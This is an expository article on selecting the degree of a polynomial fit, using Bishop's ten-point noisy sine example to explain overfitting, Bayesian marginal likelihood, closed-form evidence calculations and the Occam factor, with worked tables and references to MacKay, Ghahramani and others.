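# Choosing the Degree of a Polynomial: Marginal Likelihood, Model Complexity and Test Error

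## Fitting polynomials to ten noisy points

Polynomial regression fits a polynomial, a curve built from powers of x, to a set of measured points. The person fitting it has to choose its degree, M, which is the highest power in the polynomial. A straight line (degree 1) drawn through data that rise and fall misses the pattern. A polynomial of high degree can bend enough to pass through every point, but it then fits the measurement errors too and tends to predict the next measurement badly. Choosing the degree is a simple case of model selection, the choice between models that differ in flexibility. It makes a good teaching example because the problem can be shown on one graph and the calculations have exact solutions.

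The best-known version of this example comes from Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), a graduate textbook that opens with a small artificial data set and reuses it over several chapters.

### The data

Bishop took ten inputs x, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and computed sin(2πx) at each, which completes one full wave over that interval. He then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to each value. The results are the targets, t, that a fitted curve should predict.

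| x | sin(2πx) | target t | noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.349486 | +0.35 |
| 1/9 | 0.643 | 0.830839 | +0.19 |
| 2/9 | 0.985 | 1.007332 | +0.02 |
| 3/9 | 0.866 | 0.971507 | +0.11 |
| 4/9 | 0.342 | 0.133066 | −0.21 |
| 5/9 | −0.342 | 0.166823 | +0.51 |
| 6/9 | −0.866 | −0.848307 | +0.02 |
| 7/9 | −0.985 | −0.445686 | +0.54 |
| 8/9 | −0.643 | −0.563567 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.261502 | +0.26 |

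Nine of the ten errors point upwards. When each error is equally likely to point up or down, nine or more of ten point the same way only about 2% of the time.

Because the data are synthetic, we know the true function and can compare a fitted curve with it. The fitting procedure gets only the inputs and targets. Bishop defends the example by arguing that many real data sets have the same structure, an underlying regularity plus noise from unmeasured causes.

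### Least squares

A polynomial of degree M has M+1 coefficients, w₀ to w_M:

$$y(x,\mathbf{w}) = w_0 + w_1 x + w_2 x^2 + \dots + w_M x^M$$

The polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so doubling every coefficient doubles the height of the curve at every x. Bishop calls any model that is linear in its coefficients a linear model, even if its graph is curved.

Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the gaps between curve and targets small. For N points it minimises

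$$E(\mathbf{w}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\{y(x_n,\mathbf{w}) - t_n\}^2$$

where the factor of one half only tidies the algebra. Because y is linear in the coefficients, E is quadratic in them, so its derivatives are linear. Setting the derivatives to zero gives M+1 linear equations in M+1 unknowns, and these have a single solution as long as there are at least M+1 distinct inputs. No search or guesswork comes into it. For M = 0 the solution is just the average of the targets, which for the ten above is 0.19.

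To compare fits, Bishop uses the root-mean-square (RMS) error, √(2E/N). Dividing by N makes the error comparable across data sets of different sizes, and taking the square root gives it the same units as t. It is called the training error when computed on the ten points used to fit the coefficients, and the test error when computed on data not used in the fit. Bishop generated 100 test points the same way as the training points, with fresh noise. Since the noise has standard deviation 0.3, even the sine curve has a test error of about 0.3, and no fitted curve can be expected to do better.

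### Degrees 0, 1, 3 and 9

The table below gives the least-squares coefficients that Bishop prints for four degrees. The bottom row, the training error, follows from the ten targets.

| | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| w₁ | | −1.27 | 7.99 | 232.37 |
| w₂ | | | −25.43 | −5,321.83 |
| w₃ | | | 17.37 | 48,568.31 |
| w₄ | | | | −231,639.30 |
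| w₅ | | | | 640,042.26 |
| w₆ | | | | −1,061,800.52 |
| w₇ | | | | 1,042,400.18 |
| w₈ | | | | −557,682.99 |
| w₉ | | | | 125,201.43 |
| training RMS error | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0 |

(Readers with a first printing of the book will find the third column headed M = 6. It holds four coefficients, so it can only be a cubic, and Svensén and Bishop (2011), in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning Errata and Additional Comments*, correct the heading to M = 3.)

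The degree-0 fit is a flat line and the degree-1 fit is a line sloping down. Neither can follow a wave, and both have a large test error. The cubic rises, falls and rises again roughly where the sine does, and it is the closest of the four fits to the true curve. From degree 3 to degree 8 the test error stays low and changes little, so judged by test error alone, a cubic and a degree-8 polynomial are about equally good.

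At degree 9, the polynomial has ten coefficients and can match the ten targets exactly. The training error drops to zero, but the test error becomes very large. The curve swings wildly between the points, most of all near the ends. Halfway between the first two inputs, at x = 1/18, its height is 3.26, while the sine curve's is 0.34. Halfway between the last two, the heights are −3.70 and −0.34. In the middle of the interval, at x = 1/2, the polynomial is off by only 0.18. The polynomial has over-fitted, meaning that it has adapted to the noise in this particular sample.

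Training error does not reveal overfitting. The cubic has four adjustable coefficients, which fit some of the noise, so its training error of 0.19 is lower than the true sine curve's error of 0.29 on the same ten points. Anyone who picked the degree by training error would choose 9, and would rank even the cubic above the true curve.

### Why degree 9 predicts worse than degree 3

The result looks paradoxical because a degree-9 polynomial becomes a cubic when the coefficients of x⁴ to x⁹ are zero, so degree 9 includes every cubic. Bishop adds that the power series of sin(2πx) contains terms of every order, so each extra power ought to allow a closer approximation.

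Both points are right, but they concern which curves are available, not which one least squares selects. E depends only on the gaps between the curve and the data at the ten inputs, so the good cubic, with E = 0.19, has a higher E than any curve through all ten points. At degree 9 exactly one curve goes through all ten, and least squares selects it however it behaves between them.

How bad that curve is depends on the noise, and with evenly spaced inputs the dependence has a simple form. The top coefficient of the degree-9 polynomial through ten points with spacing 1/9 is

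$$w_9 = \frac{9^9}{9!}\,\bigl(-t_1 + 9t_2 - 36t_3 + 84t_4 - 126t_5 + 126t_6 - 84t_7 + 36t_8 - 9t_9 + t_{10}\bigr)$$

The fraction in front is about 1,068. For a smooth function, the terms in the bracket nearly cancel. With the ten exact sine values, the bracket is −0.033 and w₉ is about −35. With Bishop's noisy targets, the bracket is 117.27 and w₉ is 125,201, so almost all of the coefficient is amplified noise. (The formula gives 125,201.45 and the book's value is 125,201.43. Rounding the targets to six decimals explains the difference.) An error of 0.01 in the fifth target alone changes w₉ by more than 1,300.

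The same sum shows that high degree does no harm by itself. Without noise, the degree-9 polynomial through the ten points would stay within 0.001 of the sine curve over the whole interval, far closer than any cubic. High degree causes trouble when the points are noisy and the fitting rule minimizes only the distance to them.

More data also reduces overfitting. Bishop refits the degree-9 polynomial to 15 points and then to 100, and the oscillations shrink because ten coefficients can no longer match every target and have to average over the noise. He reports a rule of thumb that a model should have at least five or ten data points per coefficient. By that rule, ten points would justify only a constant or a straight line, and both fit badly here. Bishop also finds it unsatisfying to limit a model by the amount of data available, and would rather match its complexity to that of the problem.

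### Likelihood, prior, posterior and evidence

The probabilistic treatment of the same problem needs four terms. Bishop introduces the ideas behind them with an example about two boxes of fruit. A red box holds 2 apples and 6 oranges, and a blue box holds 3 apples and 1 orange. Someone picks the red box 40% of the time and the blue box 60%, then takes out a piece of fruit at random. The fruit is an orange, and the problem is to infer which box it came from.

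The **prior** is the probability of each box before anyone sees the fruit, here 4/10 for red and 6/10 for blue. The **likelihood** is the probability of drawing the observed fruit from a given box, which for an orange is 3/4 from the red box and 1/4 from the blue. The **evidence** is the probability of an orange averaged over the boxes, with the prior as weights, which is 3/4 × 4/10 + 1/4 × 6/10 = 9/20. The **posterior** is the probability of each box once the fruit is known. Bayes' theorem gives it as likelihood times prior, divided by evidence. For red that is 3/10 divided by 9/20, or 2/3, so the red box is now more likely than the blue.

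In curve fitting, a setting **w** of the coefficients corresponds to the box, and the ten targets correspond to the orange. The likelihood of **w** is the probability density the observed targets would have if they came from the curve with those coefficients plus Gaussian noise. Its logarithm is −E(**w**)/σ² plus a constant, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the least-squares curve also maximizes the likelihood. Bishop therefore treats over-fitting as a general property of maximum likelihood, and over-fitting by polynomials as one instance.

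Likelihoods also show the size of the differences between fits more clearly than RMS errors do. With σ = 0.3, the best cubic makes the ten targets about 20,000 times as probable as the best straight line does. The best degree-9 polynomial, which hits every target exactly, makes them only about 7 times as probable as the best cubic does. The six extra coefficients raise the likelihood relatively little, but a comparison of best fits will always favour the higher degree.

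The prior is a probability distribution over the coefficients, fixed before the data come in. It might, for instance, make values near zero likely and values in the hundreds of thousands next to impossible. The posterior is that distribution after the data have revised it. The evidence, which many authors call the marginal likelihood, belongs to the degree as a whole:

$$p(\mathbf{t}\mid M) = \int p(\mathbf{t}\mid \mathbf{w}, M)\; p(\mathbf{w}\mid M)\; d\mathbf{w}$$

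Here **t** stands for all ten targets. The first factor in the integral is the likelihood and the second is the prior. The integral can be approximated by drawing many sets of coefficients at random from the prior, calculating how probable the ten targets are under each curve, and averaging the results. The prior determines how much each curve counts towards the average, including the best fit, so a degree can have an excellent best curve and still score badly if most of the prior's weight is on curves that fit poorly.

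### Three answers to "which degree?"

One way to choose the degree is to compute the evidence for each degree and pick the one where it is highest. This uses all ten points both to fit the coefficients and to score the degree. For noisy sinusoidal data of this kind, the evidence is highest at degree 3. However, every degree needs a prior over its coefficients, and the evidence depends on that prior.

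Another way to choose the degree is to compare each fit's error on new data, such as the 100 test points above. In practice there are usually no spare test points, so people set aside part of the data, fit each degree to the rest, and keep the degree that best predicts the part set aside. Bishop objects that this wastes data. If three of the ten points are set aside, the remaining seven can determine a polynomial of degree 6 at most, and there are only three points to judge it by.

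The remaining answer is to choose a high degree and let a prior that favours small coefficients keep the curve smooth. Bishop sees no difficulty, from a Bayesian point of view, in a model with far more coefficients than data points. *Bayesian model choice*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, similarly notes that linear regression with many broad, bump-shaped functions in place of powers of x gives reasonable predictions even from a few data points, given some penalty on the coefficients, and that the exact number of functions seldom matters. Bishop adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients to E and refits the degree-9 polynomial to the same ten points. With λ = e⁻¹⁸, about 0.000000015, w₉ falls from 125,201 to 73 and the curve follows the sine closely. With λ = 1, the polynomial flattens almost to a constant and misses the wave, so λ, which sets the strength of the prior,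 needs choosing with some care, much as the degree did.

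## Choosing the degree by marginal likelihood

To choose the degree by marginal likelihood, an analyst treats the degree as another unknown and applies Bayes' theorem to it, as the fruit example did to the boxes. MacKay (1992) described this as two levels of inference. At the first level, the analyst finds the best-fitting curve for each model separately. At the second, the analyst ranks the models and may conclude that, for a particular data set, a polynomial "should probably be a cubic". *Bayesian estimate of the degree of a polynomial* (2013), written for measurement specialists, credits the method to a tutorial by Gull and describes it as undeservedly neglected.

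The evidence is an integral over all the coefficients. Such integrals are usually hard, but this one has an exact solution when the noise and the prior on the coefficients are Gaussian.

### The evidence in closed form

The prior makes each coefficient an independent Gaussian with mean zero and precision α, which is one over its variance. The noise is Gaussian with precision β, so a noise standard deviation of 0.3 means β = 1/0.09 = 11.1. Write Φ for the table of numbers with one row per input and one column per power of x. The product Φ**w** then lists the heights of the curve at the N inputs. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives

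$$p(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{w})\,p(\mathbf{w}) = \left(\frac{\beta}{2\pi}\right)^{N/2}\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}\right)^{(M+1)/2} e^{-F(\mathbf{w})}$$

$$F(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert\mathbf{t}-\Phi\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{w}$$

F is the sum of β times the least-squares error E and a term, proportional to α, that penalises large coefficients. Dividing F by β gives the penalised error that earlier reduced overfitting in the degree-9 polynomial, with λ = α/β.

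The next step is to complete the square. With a single coefficient this is school algebra: ½aw² − bw + c equals ½a(w − b/a)² plus a remainder that does not contain w. With several coefficients a matrix A takes the place of a:

$$F(\mathbf{w}) = F(\mathbf{m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{m})^{\mathsf T}A\,(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{m})$$

$$A = \alpha I + \beta\,\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi, \qquad \mathbf{m} = \beta A^{-1}\Phi^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{t}$$

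Here I is the identity matrix, and **m** is the point where F is lowest, which is also the mean of the posterior. F(**m**) does not depend on **w**, so it comes outside the integral. What stays inside is an unnormalised Gaussian, whose integral is (2π)^((M+1)/2) divided by the square root of |A|, the determinant of A. The powers of 2π cancel against those in the prior. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln p(\mathbf{t}\mid M) = \frac{M+1}{2}\ln\alpha + \frac{N}{2}\ln\beta - F(\mathbf{m}) - \frac{1}{2}\ln|A| - \frac{N}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

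Bishop derives the same expression, but his M counts coefficients, so his formula has M where this one has M+1.

The two terms containing N are the same for every degree as long as β is fixed, so they drop out of any comparison. The term −F(**m**) measures fit. An extra power of x can only lower F(**m**) or leave it where it was, because the old curve is still available with the new coefficient at zero. The complexity terms are the ones in ln α and ln|A|, and they combine into

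$$-\frac{1}{2}\ln\left|\,I + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi\,\right|$$

This quantity is never positive, and each extra power of x makes it more negative. (Adding the small penalty on **m** inside F gives the logarithm of the Occam factor, the number below one that multiplies the likelihood at **m** to give the evidence.) Raising the degree therefore increases the evidence only when the fit improves by more than the complexity term falls.

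At degree 0 every matrix in the formula is a single number, which makes it easy to try out. The ten targets sum to 1.863 and their squares sum to 4.121. Take β = 11.1 and α = 10, a prior under which the height of the flat line has a standard deviation of 0.32. Then A = 10 + 10β = 121.1 and m = β × 1.863/121.1 = 0.171, a little closer to zero than the plain average of 0.186. F(m) comes to 21.12, and the log evidence is

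$$1.15 + 12.04 - 21.12 - 2.40 - 9.19 = -19.52$$

A model with no coefficients fixes the curve at zero and treats the targets as pure noise. Its log evidence is 12.04 − 22.89 − 9.19 = −20.04. Allowing a flat line of unknown height raises the log evidence by 0.52, which makes the targets about 1.7 times as probable.

For higher degrees, ordinary software can do the linear algebra. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, fits a cubic to 25 noisy points from the same sine wave and reports the log marginal likelihood along with the curve. The university course notebook *Mini-project IIa* uses a different prior, uniform between −1,000 and 1,000 for every coefficient, and computes the evidence for degrees 0 to 8 on 20 noisy points of the curve x sin x. It uses Laplace's method, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. This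 loses almost no accuracy here, because the posterior is already Gaussian except where the edges of the prior cut it off. Running the notebook also shows that the degree with the highest evidence changes with the prior.

### Bishop's plot of the evidence

Bishop applies the formula to the sine data with α = 0.005 and plots the log evidence against the degree. That prior gives each coefficient a standard deviation of about 14. The coefficients of the least-squares cubic, which run from −25 to 17, are plausible under it. The degree-9 polynomial through all ten points is not, because its largest coefficient is about 75,000 standard deviations from zero. (Bishop does not state the noise precision for this plot.)

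The log evidence is low at degree 0 because a flat line fits the wave badly. It rises steeply at degree 1, falls at degree 2, reaches its highest value at degree 3, and declines after that.

The evidence dips at degree 2 because of the symmetry of the sine. Bishop explains that the sine is an odd function, so its polynomial expansion has no even terms. For the fit, the relevant symmetry is about the middle of the inputs, x = 1/2. The sine is also odd about that point, whereas a parabola centred there is even and cannot improve the fit. Fitting a quadratic to the ten exact sine values would therefore give the best straight line, with zero curvature. On the noisy targets, the quadratic fits a little of the noise, which lowers the training RMS error only from 0.462 to 0.459. The complexity term grows by more than this improvement adds to the evidence. At degree 3 the training error drops to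 0.187 and the evidence jumps.

Beyond degree 3, the training error falls slowly, to 0.168 at degree 8, while the complexity term keeps growing. The test error is nearly the same for degrees 3 to 8, but Bishop finds that the marginal likelihood clearly favors degree 3, the simplest model that explains the data well.

### The same calculation by hand

When the polynomial is written in powers of x, the matrix A mixes all the coefficients, so it is hard to see what each degree contributes. A different set of basis functions separates them. The table below lists the values of a constant, a straight line, a parabola and a cubic at the ten inputs, scaled to whole numbers.

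| x | target | degree 0 | degree 1 | degree 2 | degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 1 | −9 | 6 | −42 |
| 1/9 | 0.831 | 1 | −7 | 2 | 14 |
| 2/9 | 1.007 | 1 | −5 | −1 | 35 |
| 3/9 | 0.972 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 31 |
| 4/9 | 0.133 | 1 | −1 | −4 | 12 |
| 5/9 | 0.167 | 1 | 1 | −4 | −12 |
| 6/9 | −0.848 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −31 |
| 7/9 | −0.446 | 1 | 5 | −1 | −35 |
| 8/9 | −0.564 | 1 | 7 | 2 | −14 |
| 1 | 0.262 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 42 |
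| sum of squared heights | | 10 | 330 | 132 | 8,580 |
| sum of target × height | | 1.863 | −23.243 | 2.070 | 122.691 |
| projection c | | 0.589 | −1.280 | 0.180 | 1.325 |

Any two of these columns are orthogonal, meaning that their row-by-row products sum to zero. Dividing a column by the square root of its sum of squares gives it unit length. The projection c is the sum of each target times the corresponding height in the scaled column, so for the straight line it is −23.243/√330 = −1.280. It measures how much of that shape the data contain. The squared projections for degrees 0 to 9 add up to 4.121, the sum of the squared targets, so the ten projections together account for all of the data.

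The shapes up to degree M combine to give the same set of curves as the powers of x up to x^M. Only the prior changes, because independent Gaussian priors on the new coefficients do not make the old coefficients independent. Each new coefficient has prior variance s² = 1, and the noise variance is σ² = 0.09. A coefficient of 1 on a unit-length shape adds a curve with an RMS height of 0.32 at the ten inputs, close to the noise standard deviation of 0.3, so under this prior each shape typically contributes about as much as the noise.

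Because the shapes are orthogonal, a model's predictions for the ten projections are independent of one another. A model of degree lower than k has no k-th shape, and expects c_k to be pure noise with variance σ². A model of degree k or higher expects a coefficient plus noise, with variance s² + σ². The logarithm of the ratio of those two Gaussian densities, at the c_k that the data produced, is the change in log evidence from adding degree k:

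$$\Delta_k = \frac{c_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The term containing c_k² is the gain in fit. The logarithm is the complexity penalty, which is ½ ln(1 + 1/0.09) = 1.247 at every degree. The general formula gives the same penalty, because with unit-length orthogonal columns Φ^TΦ is the identity and each coefficient adds ½ ln(1 + β/α) to the complexity term, where β/α = s²/σ². *Easy computation of the Bayes factor to fully quantify Occam's razor* similarly splits the Bayes factor for one extra least-squares parameter into a likelihood ratio and a penalty that depends on the prior range.

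The next table gives the log evidence relative to the model with no coefficients. Its last column is the posterior probability of each degree if all ten were equally probable beforehand.

| degree | c² | gain in fit | cost | change | log evidence | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3471 | 1.77 | 1.25 | +0.52 | 0.52 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.6371 | 8.34 | 1.25 | +7.10 | 7.62 | 0.001 |
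| 2 | 0.0325 | 0.17 | 1.25 | −1.08 | 6.54 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.7544 | 8.94 | 1.25 | +7.70 | 14.23 | 0.706 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.00 | 1.25 | −1.24 | 12.99 | 0.204 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.03 | 1.25 | −1.21 | 11.78 | 0.061 |
| 6 | 0.0123 | 0.06 | 1.25 | −1.18 | 10.59 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.0070 | 0.04 | 1.25 | −1.21 | 9.38 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.0402 | 0.20 | 1.25 | −1.04 | 8.34 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.2829 | 1.44 | 1.25 | +0.19 | 8.53 | 0.002 |

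As in Bishop's plot, the log evidence rises at degree 1, falls at degree 2, peaks at degree 3 and then declines.

The rise of 0.52 at degree 0 matches the direct calculation with α = 10, since a variance of 1 on the coefficient of the unit-length constant is a variance of 0.1 on the height of the line. The rise is an accident of the sample, because the ten exact sine values average zero and the true projection on the constant is therefore zero. The mostly positive errors raised c to 0.589, nearly two noise standard deviations.

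The signal is in degrees 1 and 3. The exact sine values would give projections of −1.36 on the straight line and 1.61 on the cubic, and the noisy data give −1.28 and 1.32. The cubic rises, falls and rises again, as the sine does. Adding the downward-sloping line lowers the cubic's right end and raises its left end, bringing both close to zero.

A projection c raises the evidence only if c² exceeds 0.245, which is the penalty of 1.247 divided by the 5.10 that each unit of c² contributes. The absolute value of c must therefore exceed 0.49, or about 1.65 noise standard deviations. If a given shape is absent from the underlying function, noise alone produces a projection this large about one time in ten.

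That threshold explains why maximizing the evidence does not select degree 5. The sine has a fifth-degree component, but its projection on these inputs is −0.26, which is smaller in magnitude than the noise standard deviation and well short of 0.49. Even if noise had not changed this projection, adding degrees 4 and 5 would have lowered the evidence. The projection grows roughly as the square root of the number of points, so with several dozen points from the same curve, adding these degrees would begin to raise the evidence. Degree 3 is therefore the choice for ten points at this noise level, not a property of the sine wave, which is not a polynomial of any degree.

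The small rise in log evidence at degree 9 is noise. The projection there is 117.27/√48,620 = 0.53, where 117.27 is the same noise-dominated bracket that gave the interpolating polynomial its enormous top coefficient. Noise alone would produce a projection this large about one time in thirteen, so it isn't surprising to see one among six superfluous shapes. The gain in fit slightly exceeds the complexity penalty, but the log evidence at degree 9 is still 5.7 lower than at degree 3, because degrees 4 to 8 each lowered it by more than one unit.

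The same scoring applies to the sine curve, treated as a model with no adjustable coefficients. Its log evidence is 18.24 on the table's scale, four units above the cubic's, so the targets are about 55 times as probable under the sine curve as under the cubic. The cubic, however, has the lower training error.

### How strong the preference for degree 3 is

Turning evidence into probabilities also requires a prior over the degrees. Bishop gives all models equal prior probability for simplicity, and the last column of the table uses the same prior. The posterior probabilities are then 0.71 for degree 3, 0.20 for degree 4 and 0.06 for degree 5. Halving the prior probability with each additional degree would raise the posterior probability of degree 3 to 0.85.

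The case against too low a degree is much stronger than the case against too high a one. The Bayes factor for the cubic is about 2,200 over the quadratic and 745 over the straight line, but only 3.5 over degree 4. That is almost the largest value any ten targets could give under this prior, because an unnecessary shape lowers the log evidence by at most 1.247, when its projection is exactly zero, which limits the Bayes factor to e^1.247 ≈ 3.48. A shape that is present in the data raises the evidence by a factor that grows exponentially with c². "Clear preference" therefore fairly describes the evidence against degrees 0 to 2, but is rather strong for degree 4. If the experiment were repeated with fresh noise, degree 4 would have higher evidence than degree 3 about one time in ten.

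Bishop treats choosing the single most probable degree as an approximation to the full Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all the degrees, each weighted by its posterior probability. The approximation is good for these data. The projections on degrees 4 and 5 are so small that the posterior mean curves of degrees 3, 4 and 5 differ by less than 0.05 at each of the ten inputs, compared with noise of 0.3.

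The same small projections help to explain Bishop's flat test error. At the ten inputs, the least-squares cubic and the least-squares polynomial of degree 8 differ by an RMS distance of only 0.08, even though the cubic's marginal likelihood is about 360 times higher. Most of that factor is the accumulated penalty for the five extra coefficients, which barely change the fit at those inputs.

### When the noise level is unknown

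Both calculations so far fix the noise level, which an analyst with real measurements may not know. Ghahramani (2013), in *Bayesian non-parametrics and the probabilistic approach to modelling*, instead puts an inverse-gamma prior on the noise variance and a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, using eight data points and polynomials of degree 0 to 7. The inverse gamma is a distribution over positive numbers, chosen because the integral over the variance then also has an exact solution. The degree-7 least-squares curve passes through all eight points and swings sharply up and down between them.

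For each degree, Ghahramani also draws 20 curves at random from the posterior. These samples show that many quite different curves remain plausible after eight observations, and that the least-squares curve can be very unlike a typical sample. He argues that a fully Bayesian method cannot overfit in the usual sense because it averages over the coefficients instead of selecting a best set.

No single degree stands out in Ghahramani's evidence plot. Degrees 0, 1, 2 and 3 all have considerably higher evidence than the higher degrees, whose bars are too short to see. Ghahramani finds this plausible given the data. Eight points are enough to dismiss the flexible models but not to tell whether the underlying relation is flat, straight or curved.

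The unknown noise variance probably accounts for part of this spread, and the ten sine points show how. Suppose the analyst does not know σ and treats every order of magnitude of σ as equally likely. Let the prior variance of each coefficient be 11.1 times the noise variance, the same ratio as in the table. The evidence for degree M is then proportional to

$$(1+11.1)^{-(M+1)/2}\;R_M^{-5}, \qquad R_M = 4.121 - 0.917\sum_{k=0}^{M}c_k^2$$

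where the exponent 5 is half the number of data points. R is a measure of the misfit that remains at degree M.

Degree 3 still has the highest probability, 0.68, but the low degrees are much closer behind. The Bayes factor for the cubic over the straight line falls from 745 to 42, and over the flat line from about 900,000 to 150. With σ fixed at 0.3, the targets 1.007 and −0.848 were errors of about three standard deviations each under the flat line. With σ free, they can be ordinary errors in noisier measurements. The Bayes factor for the cubic over degree 4 stays at about 3.5, because the two models leave almost the same misfit and so imply almost the same noise.

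## Why the marginal likelihood penalises flexible models

The calculation for the ten sine points contained no explicit penalty on high degrees, yet each degree from 4 to 8 lowered the log evidence by more than one unit. This happens because any model, polynomial or not, combines with its prior to give a probability to every possible data set, and those probabilities sum to one (for continuous measurements, they are densities that integrate to one). A model that covers many kinds of data set can therefore give only a little probability to each.

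### Probability spread over data sets

A straight-line model gives almost all of its probability to targets that lie near some line of moderate slope. A degree-9 model spreads its probability over those targets and also over waves and zigzags. If the observed targets lie near a line, both models can account for them, but the straight-line model gives them higher probability.

The ten-point calculation shows this with a single number, the projection c of the targets on the fourth-degree shape. Under both models c is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the cubic and 1.04 for degree 4. Both curves enclose an area of one, so the wider curve is lower in the middle. At c = 0 the density is 1.33 under the cubic and 0.38 under degree 4. Their ratio, about 3.5, is the limit found earlier on the Bayes factor for the cubic over degree 4. The curves cross at c = ±0.49,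 and beyond those points adding the fourth-degree term raises the evidence.

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, drew this argument as a diagram that many later authors copied. The horizontal axis stands for all possible data sets, with a tall narrow hump for the simple model and a low broad one for the flexible model. It was only a sketch. Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, computed a real version, for a problem small enough that they could list every data set. (Occam's razor is the principle that one should not prefer an unnecessarily complex explanation to a simpler one.)

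Murray and Ghahramani's data set is a 3 × 3 grid with a cross or a circle at each of the nine positions, which makes 2⁹ = 512 possible labellings. They compared four models. One has no parameters and gives every labelling a probability of 1/512. The others use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a point's coordinates into the probability of a cross. The one-weight model uses only the horizontal coordinate, and the two-weight model uses both coordinates. The three-weight model adds a constant, so the boundary between crosses and circles need not pass through the centre of the grid. Every weight has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 10. To estimate the evidence, they drew 100 million sets of weights from the prior and averaged the probability of each labelling over them.

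The one-weight model puts about 82% of its probability on sixteen labellings, those whose left column is all crosses and whose right column is all circles, or the reverse, with any marks in the middle column. With this prior each has a probability of about 0.051, against 0.002 under the model with no parameters. The three-weight model can produce the same labellings, but it also spreads its probability over boundaries in other directions and positions. For the labelling with crosses in the left and middle columns and circles in the right, some settings of the three weights fit better than any setting of two weights can, but the two-weight model still has the higher evidence. The three-weight model has the highest evidence on labellings that the others fit badly, such as nine identical marks.

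Surprisingly, the model with no parameters has the highest evidence on a large share of the 512 labellings, the ones that no straight boundary separates. It spreads its probability more widely than the other models, which makes it complex in the sense that matters for the evidence. Murray and Ghahramani conclude that counting parameters has no real meaning here. They point out that another parameter-free model could give probability 1/8 to each of eight chosen labellings and have higher evidence than all four models on those. The prior can mislead in the same way. A standard deviation of 10 on each weight allows large weights, which make sharp boundaries, so a prior that looks vague is quite specific about labellings. A narrower prior would have moved the three logistic models closer to the parameter-free one.

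The evidence penalises whatever spreads probability over more data sets. It penalises a higher polynomial degree because, under ordinary priors, raising the degree has this effect. MacKay made the same point to the statistician Andrew Gelman in a blog exchange, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), using the example of a function with infinitely many parameters and a single number controlling how wiggly it is. The data still support some values of that number over others. In the talk slides *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference*, Fortuin (2026) goes further, arguing that there is no practical universal definition of simplicity, only simplicity relative to a prior or a representation.

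### The Occam factor

Normalisation explains why there is a penalty, and an example in which two theories both fit the data perfectly helps show how large it is. In the textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, MacKay (2003) considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed integer. Another is that each number x is followed by cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions. With c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11, the cubic rule also reproduces the sequence exactly, and it gives −19.9 as the next term.

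Suppose the first number and the added integer could each be anything from −50 to 50. Only one pair of values gives the observed sequence, so its probability under the addition theory is (1/101)², or about 0.0001. For the cubic theory, let the numerators of the three fractions also run from −50 to 50, and the denominators from 1 to 50. Counting the different ways of writing the same fraction, MacKay gets a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹² for the sequence under this theory. The data therefore favour the addition theory by about forty million to one, entirely because the cubic theory allowed more alternatives.

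With real-valued coefficients one compares widths instead of counting. Take a model with a single coefficient w and a uniform prior over a range of width Δ_prior, so that the prior density is 1/Δ_prior. If the likelihood has one peak at ŵ, the area under it is roughly the height of the peak times its width, Δ_post. Then

$$p(\mathbf{t}\mid M)=\int p(\mathbf{t}\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw\;\approx\; p(\mathbf{t}\mid \hat w)\times\frac{\Delta_{\text{post}}}{\Delta_{\text{prior}}}$$

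The fraction is the Occam factor. In *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020) define the width as the area under the likelihood within the prior range, divided by the likelihood's peak height. This definition makes the formula exact for a uniform prior. They also note that the evidence is a weighted average of likelihoods, so it cannot exceed the highest one. An Occam factor measured from the best fit is therefore at most one.

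MacKay interprets the Occam factor by counting submodels. If the posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior, the model amounts to ten distinguishable submodels, and the data have eliminated nine of them. A model whose coefficient must take a very precise value to fit the data therefore has a very small Occam factor, which penalises it heavily.

A Gaussian prior changes the formula slightly because it also makes values far from zero less probable. In the ten-point example, the coefficient of the cubic shape has a prior standard deviation of 1 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.287. Its posterior mean is 1.215, where the prior density is 0.478 times its value at zero, so the Occam factor is 0.287 × 0.478 = 0.137. Including the coefficient makes the targets about 16,000 times as probable at the posterior mean, so the evidence rises by a factor of 16,000 × 0.137, or about 2,200, as found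 before. Including the fourth-degree coefficient hardly changes the likelihood, so the evidence is multiplied by roughly 0.287.

With several coefficients the widths become volumes. If the posterior is Gaussian, its volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant of A, the matrix from the closed-form calculation:

$$p(\mathbf{t}\mid M)= p(\mathbf{t}\mid \mathbf{m})\;\times\; p(\mathbf{m})\,(2\pi)^{(M+1)/2}\,|A|^{-1/2}$$

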